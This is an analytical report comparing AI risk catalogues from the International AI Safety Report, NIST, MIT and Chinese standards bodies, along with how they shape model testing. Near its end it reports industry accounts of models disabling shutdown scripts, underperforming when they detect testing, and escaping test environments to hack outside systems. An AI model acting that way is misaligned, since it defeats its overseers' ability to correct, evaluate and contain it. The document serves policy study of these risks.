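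The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. They review evidence and do not recommend specific policies. For example, the report describes how strong the evidence is that models help novices make biological weapons, but it contains no instruction to test models for this ability.

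The United States is no longer on the panel. Its nominee in 2025 came from the Commerce Department, which also houses the US testing centre. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nominees from the other 29 of the original 30 countries. American companies still take part as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Three groups in two editions

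The three groups differ in how the harm comes about. Risks from malicious use arise when people deliberately use AI to hurt others. Risks from malfunctions arise when AI causes harm that its users did not intend. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

A preliminary version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), also had a group for "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning conditions that contribute to several risks. The January 2025 edition no longer had a separate group for these. The February 2026 edition kept the three groups but cut the number of risks from 13 to eight.

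| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
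| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global divide in AI research and development | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No section |
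| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

The one new entry, human autonomy, covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Evidence of this risk includes early signs that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking and that a small share of AI companion users become lonelier. The discussion of open-weight models also moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management.

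Bengio explains in the foreword to the 2026 edition that, after extensive consultation, the writers narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought a careful review would be most useful where the science was least certain, and they wanted to complement other work, including a new UN scientific panel's work on AI. The US testing centre has almost the opposite mandate, which is to focus on "demonstrable" risks.

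This reason explains only some of the cuts. The 2025 edition listed biased outputs and privacy violations among well-established harms, along with scams, non-consensual sexual images and unreliability. The 2026 edition still covers the last three, although they are no more "emerging" than bias. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park may better explain the choice. It associated frontier AI with misuse, control and cybersecurity, and treated fairness and privacy as broader impacts of AI.

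Between the two editions, the team published two shorter updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October because, according to its foreword, AI was changing too fast for a yearly publication. It covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risk, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. In the second, which has the same main title, Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025) reviewed safeguards and risk management.

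### The two meanings of "systemic risk"

EU law uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, however the harm comes about. An epidemic started by one terrorist using one model could be a systemic risk under the AI Act, but the Safety Report would class it as malicious use. None of the four risks that the EU Code always requires companies to assess belongs to the Safety Report's systemic group. Three correspond to entries under malicious use, and the fourth, loss of control, is listed under malfunctions.

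A footnote in the 2026 edition warns readers about the difference, but summaries can easily omit it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, described the edition's three groups under the heading "What Emerging Risks Does GPAI Pose?" and explained systemic risks as broader harms to society. "GPAI" is the usual abbreviation for general-purpose AI in discussions of the AI Act. A compliance officer who knew that the Act requires companies to assess systemic risks could conclude from this summary that the duty concerned jobs and human autonomy, and that biological weapons belonged to another category. However, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, includes cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among systemic risks.

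Some risks could be systemic in both senses. Mass unemployment would result from widespread use, and it might also be specific to the most capable models if no others could replace most office workers. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the term in a third sense, applying it to online platforms. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Code's entry on harmful manipulation partly overlaps with that act's provisions.

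### Who cites it and who uses its groups

Many documents cite the Safety Report. The one with the closest ties to the testing institutes is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from July 2026. It draws on research proposals from the Safety Report, and its more than 100 contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office.

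Summit hosts have also given the Safety Report a platform. Bengio's team presented the interim version in Seoul in 2024, published the first full edition just before the Paris summit in 2025, and timed the second for the Delhi summit in 2026. Giving the report a platform does not commit governments to anything, however. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing that Bengio co-wrote, argues that the summits' informal structure and host-driven agendas limit their long-term effect on policy. The summits' influence on the report is easier to trace, because the 2026 edition cites the Bletchley declaration when explaining its scope.

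Official texts adopt the three groups much less often. Australia's Department of Industry uses them on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June, but only to summarise the findings for the public. The page gives no instruction to test for those risks. The Singapore agenda uses a different part of the Safety Report, its layered approach to managing risk. The agenda's four main parts are risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues sort the same research by policy area under seven headings of their own, including child safety, mental health and open-weight models.

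Even if a body used the same risk groups as the Safety Report, that would not prove it had copied them. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung sorted nine risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks in *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), before any version of the Safety Report existed.

The Safety Report's influence on the EU Code is harder to establish. The Code's drafters cite a recital of the AI Act for "international approaches", but the European Parliament adopted the Act, including this recital, in March 2024, two months before the interim version of the Safety Report came out. The recital therefore cannot have come from the report. The drafters did know the Safety Report, since Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the first edition's lead writer, were among the Code's chairs and vice-chairs. This makes some influence on the Code likely, but the Code's four specified risks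 do not follow the Safety Report's groups, and the Code's first draft already contained all four in November 2024, before the first full edition of the report.

### Whether anyone changed their tests

None of these documents records a government institute or company adding or dropping a test because of the Safety Report. Convincing evidence would be a work plan that cited the report as the reason for covering a new risk, or at least a change in testing that came soon after an edition of the report and had no other obvious cause.

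Such a change would be most likely at the British institute, because it helps run the secretariat. But the institute named its first areas for evaluation in 2023, before any version of the Safety Report came out. Its May 2025 research agenda included criminal misuse and human influence. Nine months later, the 2026 edition's headings referred to "criminal activity" and "influence" for the first time. The writers may have chosen these words independently, but any influence probably ran from the institute to the Safety Report.

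Information from companies' tests has flowed into the report. The 2025 edition cites one company's decision to raise its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium" as evidence that the risk was growing. The 2026 edition reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. It also counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year. The companies had already chosen these risks and tested for them before the report summarised the results.

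The Safety Report could most plausibly affect future testing through the Singapore agenda. In it, Bengio and colleagues ask for more studies of how much models help would-be attackers, harder cyber evaluations, and tests that still work when a model recognises it is being tested. Institute staff who helped write these requests may well act on them, but the agenda lists these staff as individual contributors and does not commit their employers to the work.

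The lists with the most influence on testing also include very few of the systemic risks. The EU's four specified risks, the three American state laws and the US centre's mandate all leave out labour markets and human autonomy. One likely reason is that a tester can give a model a hacking task before release, but the model's effect on employment depends on how thousands of firms use it afterwards.

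### Objections to the grouping

The Safety Report's risk categories overlap. The Hugging Face breach began as a malfunction, but the harm was a cyberattack, which the report puts under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues accept that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Overlap is acceptable in a review of evidence, because a reader can consult both sections. It would be more of a problem in a law or an institute's mandate, where a risk's category can affect what gets tested.

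*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, objects to the way the Safety Report treats malfunctions. Dobbe argues that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. The objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way technology, people and organisations interact. For example, a model might calculate drug doses correctly every time, but patients could still die if a hospital's software passed it their weight in pounds instead of kilograms, an error that tests of the model alone would miss.

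The second edition partly addresses this criticism. It lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers and has a new section on making society more resilient to AI failures. But that section is about managing risks, and the entry under malfunctions is still called "reliability challenges".

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the Safety Report's three groups alongside several rival schemes, one of which has separate categories for an AI race and for failures within organisations. The Safety Report treats competitive pressure mainly as an obstacle to managing risks. That is defensible, because a race is a cause of harm and not a harm in itself, but someone who used only the eight headings as a checklist would not think to examine whether a developer was cutting its testing short to beat a rival.

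The narrower scope of the 2026 edition creates a similar problem for anyone who treats it as a full list, because bias, privacy and the environment no longer have sections. Its justification is that other bodies cover these subjects, above all the UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. The panel had not published its findings when that edition came out in February. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains in it, including human rights, the environment and child safety. These are broad fields of study that cover the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. An institute testing for risks under "human rights, information and democracy" would still have to decide which specific risk to test for.

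## Broad catalogues of AI harm from NIST and MIT

Two American catalogues, both much broader than the 2026 Safety Report, cover bias, privacy and the environment, which the report left to other bodies. NIST's guidance document on generative AI names twelve risks, and a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has more than 1,700 entries collected from other people's lists. Neither catalogue creates a legal duty by itself.

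### NIST's twelve risks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as general advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Later that year, Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to write a companion for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is that companion, usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or its number, AI 600-1. A profile applies the general framework to one technology or setting.

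The Profile covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
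| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal information, including identifying people from anonymous data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing resources used to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Relying on AI too much, distrusting it without good reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
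| Information integrity | Easier production of misleading content, including for disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and more ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented, among other material |
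| Value chain and component integration | Data and other components from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted or can trace |

The list is alphabetical, not ranked by importance. It also mixes different kinds of entries. Confabulation is something a model does, intellectual property is something it can harm, and the value chain is a place where problems start.

In 2024, NIST included only risks with some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Loss of control therefore has no entry, although the executive order that commissioned the Profile had mentioned models evading human control. CBRN has an entry, although NIST reported that language models had offered minimal help beyond that of a search engine in recent studies of biological threats. The difference is defensible because researchers had at least begun to measure the biological risk. But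 a company that worked only from the Profile's twelve headings would have had no obvious place for an agent that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did two years later.

In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could sort the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and societal risks, a scheme it took partly from the interim Safety Report. Official documents rarely use this grouping, and NIST offers it only as an option. The groups also overlap, since data privacy appears in all three.

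### From a risk to a suggested action

The general framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which it uses AI and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers tests and other assessments, and "manage" covers how it responds to the results. Each function has categories and subcategories. The Profile lists just over 200 suggested actions under these subcategories and labels each with the risks it addresses.

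One action under "govern", for example, is to prepare a test plan before developing highly capable models, so that the developer can check them periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. NIST labels this action with two risks, "CBRN information or capabilities" and "information security". A company worried about weapons can collect every action with the first label. A company that already has a testing team can use the labels to see which of the twelve risks its tests address. NIST leaves the thresholds to the organisation, so two companies could take the same action and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

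The actions do not cover the twelve risks evenly. Most concern the subjects that NIST's public working group concentrated on: governance, testing before release, the disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where a piece of content came from. Only a few, such as estimating how much energy and water a model uses, concern the environment.

### How voluntary guidance acquires force

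The Profile is voluntary, and NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the underlying framework as voluntary too. Both can still have legal effects when a contract or statute refers to them.

Procurement is one way to make the framework binding. If a government agency requires a supplier to follow the framework as a condition of a contract, a supplier that ignores it breaks the contract, even though it breaks no AI law. The framework already has some role inside the federal government. In *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*, Schlenoff said NIST planned to give agencies more guidance on using it to carry out instructions from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets government-wide rules on buying and using AI. That guidance is for agencies and does not by itself bind their suppliers.

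State law can have a more direct effect. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a few uses of AI, such as deliberately manipulating people into harming themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company may still ignore the Profile, but it would lose an easy way to qualify for the defence. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, tied a similar defence to the general framework.

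It is hard to say what "substantially complies" means for a document made up of optional suggestions. NIST encourages organisations to tailor their work to their circumstances and to how severe and likely each harm is. A company that skipped every suggested action on the environment could therefore argue that it had used the Profile as intended. A court would probably focus mostly on the risks connected with the violation before it.

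References to national standards are a weaker route. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards. A developer could cite the Profile in that description, but only the few entries relevant to catastrophic risk would matter. The developer could also argue that NIST's guidance is not a standard.

### The instruction to remove subjects

On 23 July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than 16 months later, NIST has not published the revised framework. The online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* acknowledges the instruction and describes a new version as in progress, but it still reproduces the 2023 text. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March slide deck, listed the revision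 among the agency's tasks under the plan.

NIST has kept working on other AI guidance. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, and in November it issued a new draft of its classification of attacks on machine-learning systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). NIST has not explained why the framework is taking longer.

The instruction names the framework, not the Generative AI Profile, but three of the Profile's twelve entries cover closely related subjects: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If NIST applied the instruction to the Profile too, it could narrow these entries without deleting them. For instance, the bias entry covers models that work badly in some languages, which is a product defect regardless of one's view of diversity policy. The environmental entry could drop any link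 to climate change and still cover water use.

Because the Texas defence depends on the most recent version of the Profile, any such change by NIST could also alter what a company must do to qualify for the defence, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

The documents' titles may also change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing documents do not need rewriting, so the framework and the Profile keep their titles for now. New editions would presumably use the new term, while the Texas act would still cite the old title. A court would probably accept the successor as the same document, but a defendant might first have to argue that it is.

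### How MIT built its repository

NIST started by asking what could go wrong with generative AI, while the MIT AI Risk Repository started with existing lists of risks. Peter Slattery, who led the MIT project, told TechCrunch (*MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks*, 2024) that his team had needed such a database for its own work and realised that many others did too.

The team searched academic databases and preprint collections for documents that set out a framework or classification of AI risks. They also followed citations and asked experts to suggest missing documents. From thousands of search results they kept 43 documents. They copied each category of risk into a spreadsheet, with its description and its place in the source. They did not merge duplicates, so if 20 frameworks each had an entry on privacy, the database had at least 20 such entries.

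To sort the entries, the researchers began with existing classifications and adjusted them until the extracted risks fitted. They ended up with two classifications and applied both to the same entries.

The causal classification sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether the cause arises before or after the model's release. If someone secretly corrupts a model's training data, the cause is human, intentional and pre-release. If a chatbot mistakenly recommends a fatal dose of a drug, the cause is AI, unintentional and post-release. Entries that fit neither option for one of these questions, often because the source did not specify a cause, go under "other".

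The other classification sorts risks by subject into seven domains, each divided into subdomains. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists 23 subdomains. The team has since added a 24th for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other.

The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from the 43 documents. In December 2025, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced version 4, which has more than 1,700 categories from 74 documents. The nine newest sources include studies of reported incidents and a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. They also include a British government discussion paper from 2023, so even a prominent document can take two years to enter the database.

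In the first version, 63 percent of the source documents covered unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, the most common subdomain. Competitive dynamics, such as developers rushing to beat each other, appeared in 12 percent. Only one document (2 percent) covered the welfare and rights of AI systems. The average document covered about a third of the subdomains, and none covered all of them.

### The Code's four risks against MIT's 24 subdomains

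A catalogue this broad is useful for finding what a shorter list leaves out. The table compares the four specified risks in the EU Code (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) with MIT's current subdomains. A subdomain counts as covered if it overlaps substantially with at least one of the four risks, even if part of it falls outside them.

| MIT domain | Subdomains | Covered, at least in part | Remaining |
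|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | None | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | None | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 | None | 2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | None | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | None | 6 |
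| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; AI with dangerous capabilities | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 19 |

The four risks overlap with five subdomains, which leaves 19 unmatched, though some of the matches are debatable. The Code's entry on manipulation doesn't cover most ordinary fraud, so a stricter reader would reject that match and count 20. A more generous reader might treat multi-agent risks and the loss of human agency as parts of loss of control and count 17. On any of these counts, the compulsory list leaves out at least two-thirds of the subdomains.

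Several of the 19 subdomains, such as privacy and the environment, still come up in the Code's open search. Testers could not examine a model for all the others. "Governance failure", for example, concerns institutions that regulate AI badly, which no test of a model would reveal. By a rough count, a developer could usefully test for about half of the 19 before release, including toxic content, privacy leaks, unequal performance and unreliability.

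The comparison also shows a weakness in MIT's catalogue, which puts cyberattacks and weapons in a single subdomain, while the Code treats CBRN and cyber offence as separate risks. A developer that stopped testing for biological weapons but still tested for hacking would cover that subdomain, even though it had dropped one of the Code's four risks completely.

Researchers have made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (CSET, 2026) describes how CSET and MIT mapped more than 1,000 laws, policies and other documents from the AGORA archive to several classifications, including MIT's classification of risks. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring MIT's data on risks, incidents and governance documents together. A legislator could use it to look for a kind of harm with many reported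 incidents and few rules. None of the short lists could support that search, because a risk has to be in the classification before anyone can see that the law doesn't cover it.

### Ranking, overlap and counting

Both catalogues can be criticised for not showing readers which risks to assess first. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, but doesn't consistently estimate either for its twelve entries. A testing team with money for three evaluations would get little help from the Profile in choosing them. NIST could reply that priorities depend on the user, because a hospital should worry more about confabulation than a games company does. That is a good reply for businesses that use AI, but a weaker one for the developer of a frontier model, which has to consider all its users.

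When MIT launched its AI risk database, Kobie reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that outside experts would next rank the risks, and that the project would then compare the results with AI developers' public documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now publishes a survey of experts on which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm, both if developers and governments carry on as usual and if they take pragmatic steps to reduce it. The survey is separate from the database, so someone who consults only the database still sees fraud and mass-casualty weapons listed with no indication of which matters more.

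Overlap between categories is harder to fix. If a stranger uses a model to find a woman's home address from her photographs, the case involves both a privacy risk and a malicious user. MIT's researchers could reasonably put it in either domain, and their choice affects the totals for both. NIST's system allows an action to have several labels, which avoids this choice but makes it harder to tell how much work any one risk receives.

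The repository's counts are easy to mistake for measures of importance. Only one document in the first version covered the welfare of AI systems, which is evidence that few authors had written about it, not that it matters little. Popular subjects can also gain entries because later authors borrow from earlier ones. The number of entries depends heavily on how finely each author divides the subject. The April 2025 update added about 600 categories from nine frameworks, or roughly 67 each, while the December 2025 update added about 200 from another nine, or roughly 22 each. This difference doesn't show that the April frameworks covered three times as much danger.

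## Chinese risk lists, from content security to frontier risk

China has one risk list that companies must test against and a much broader one that is only guidance. The compulsory list contains 31 risks, most of which concern what a chatbot writes, such as calls to overthrow the state or insults to an ethnic group. The guidance covers unemployment, pressure on electricity supplies, and the dangers that dominate the European and American lists, including weapons and loss of control. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) wrote both lists. It drafts standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

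### The legal basis for the test

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers need this assessment for filing, the procedure by which they register a service with the regulator.

The Measures do not specify the content of the assessment. TC260 did so in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A provider checks its service against the document and submits a report when it files.

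This duty depends on how a company uses a model, whereas the EU and California start from the amount of computation used to train it. TC260-003 covers only services for the public in mainland China, so a small model behind a public chatbot there needs the assessment, but a far more powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratories doesn't.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), succeeded TC260-003 on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same 31 risks and almost the same test. "GB/T" means that the standard is officially only recommended, as a catalogue entry confirms (State Administration for Market Regulation and China National Standardization Administration, *Cybersecurity technology*, 2025). It has practical force because the regulation makes the assessment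 compulsory and officials use the standard to judge it. The EU Code works in a similar way. TC260-003 even let a provider use different safeguards if it could prove that they worked equally well.

### The 31 risks

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
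| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, or content too unreliable to help the user | 20 |

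The last group mainly concerns services such as medical information, psychological counselling and automatic control, where a wrong answer could do more damage than usual.

The five groups closely follow the duties in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Many entries also resemble China's older rules on online content, which name 11 types of illegal and 9 types of "unhealthy" information. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared a draft of the list with those rules and found that the prohibitions generally matched but were not a complete copy. Regulators have therefore mostly extended their existing control of online content to model-generated text and images.

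Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". They leave the list partly open but, unlike the EU Code, don't create a duty to search for new kinds of danger.

### From the list to a score

The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out a bad answer. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of these, including 850 on the first two groups, and the provider decides how to divide the rest. It also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. Testers then draw random samples from each bank.

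| What testers check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions from the main bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% contain no listed risk |
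| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% contain no listed risk |

Testers check the answers to questions from the main bank both by hand and with software. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must inspect a sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy.

The questions that a model should not refuse must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. In a sample of 300 such questions, the model may refuse no more than 15. Without these rules, a cautious provider might train its chatbot to refuse anything about politics.

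The 90 percent pass rate applies to the whole sample, so a model can fail badly on one risk and still pass. The list guarantees that testers will ask about each risk, but it sets no minimum score for any of them. Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 on privacy. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of the privacy questions. If the model gave away private information on all 10, its score would fall by only one percentage point.

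Providers can do all this themselves or hire an outside assessor. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign an in-house report. The report could conclude that the service only partly met the requirements, and TC260-003 didn't specify what the regulator should do in that case.

Some of the numbers were also less binding than they look. The 2024 document required coverage of all 31 risks but only recommended having 2,000 questions, and falling short of that number did not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard puts the list and the test methods in appendices marked "for reference", but the 90 percent pass rate is in the main text, and nobody can calculate it without the list.

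### The frontier clause that disappeared

TC260-003 did mention frontier risks. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

But this clause was in chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. A provider therefore did not have to write test questions on these dangers, meet a pass rate for them, or mention them in its report. The requirements and risk list in the 2025 standard contain no such clause. The drafters may have dropped it because it had no test attached, or because TC260 had by then covered the subject in separate guidance.

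If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, a tester could still mark the answer as illegal content or as a danger to someone's health. But the provider does not have to include a question about nerve agents in the test. Even if it did, the tester would record only that the answer was unacceptable, without finding out whether the instructions worked or how much they would help someone with no training in chemistry.

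One subject, back doors, has moved the other way. Providers must now inspect their models for them regularly, and the American testing centre is also supposed to look for them in foreign systems.

### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260 separately publishes guidance called the AI Safety Governance Framework, with a new version every September since 2024. This non-binding framework describes risks, suggests technical countermeasures, and advises developers and users.

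TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, divided into those inherent in the technology and those that come from applying it. Some appear on few Western lists, including "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips. A more familiar risk is that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Another, listed under ethical risks, is that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

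Version 2.0 (September 2025) therefore introduced neither subject, although some commentary gives that impression. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, count weapons misuse among the areas where the coverage of risks evolved significantly. Elsewhere in the article they say, more accurately, that the discussion became deeper.

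The new version explained how AI could help extremists design and make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Models learn from very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some can also retrieve further documents while they work, according to passages quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Version 1.0 already included one countermeasure, removing sensitive weapons data from training sets.

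To address loss of control, TC260 added a governing principle and an appendix on trustworthy AI. Developers should build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, and include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also warned that it could not rule out a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence.

The 2025 version had a third class, "derivative" risks, for wider effects on society such as falling demand for labour, heavy use of electricity and water, and emotional dependence on human-like AI. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it also set five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use the AI, how capable it is and how widely they use it. These levels could justify stricter tests for the most capable models, whereas the 31 risks get the same treatment in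 every public service.

TC260 released the current version on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped to write it under the CAC's guidance. The most important change is that the framework no longer treats loss of control only as a prediction. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists misbehaviour by models among the risks inherent in the technology, and describes industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. In other reports, models broke out of test environments and hacked real outside systems to improve their scores. This behaviour closely resembles the Hugging Face breach, though the text names no company.

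TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a problem for its own filing test, which consists largely of questions and answers. A model that detected the test questions could give acceptable answers to all 1,000 and behave differently with the public.

Version 3.0 also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Someone might steal an agent's credentials, tamper with its tools or corrupt its memory, or the agent might misunderstand what its user wants. TC260 has a separate entry for autonomous cyberattacks, in which an agent with a legitimate task decides on its own to attack a computer system. A new appendix deals with managing the risks of agents.

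### Voluntary commitments and research evaluations

Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments on AI safety. An industry alliance published a set in December 2024, and a broader group of Chinese institutions released an expanded version in July 2025 that added the prevention of frontier risks. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology would work with signatories on disclosure and testing. A signatory that broke its promise by doing no frontier testing would not be violating any law.

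In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the closest Chinese counterpart to Western developers' safety frameworks. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, divides frontier risks into four categories, including misuse, accidents and loss of control, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The framework sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

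A technical report that month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied these thresholds to recent models. The researchers tested for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. They found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none had crossed it for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. These results are well over a year old and are a poor guide to current models, particularly on cyber offence.

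The evaluations cover much of what the filing test omits. Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped draft TC260-003, so at least some of the experts behind the compulsory test work on frontier risks. A lack of expertise is therefore a less likely explanation for the omission.

### Newer rules on companions and agents

China has made or planned several other rules since 2025, including a guide that TC260 issued in September 2025 on responding to security incidents in generative AI services. Lexiscn's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) describes how the guide classifies and grades incidents. The guide covers what a provider does after an incident, so it adds no test before release.

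A regulation on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in mid-July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity. Guidance from TC260 had warned about emotional dependence on such products ten months earlier. The regulation addressed a risk that the guidance had already raised, but the timing doesn't prove that the guidance led to it.

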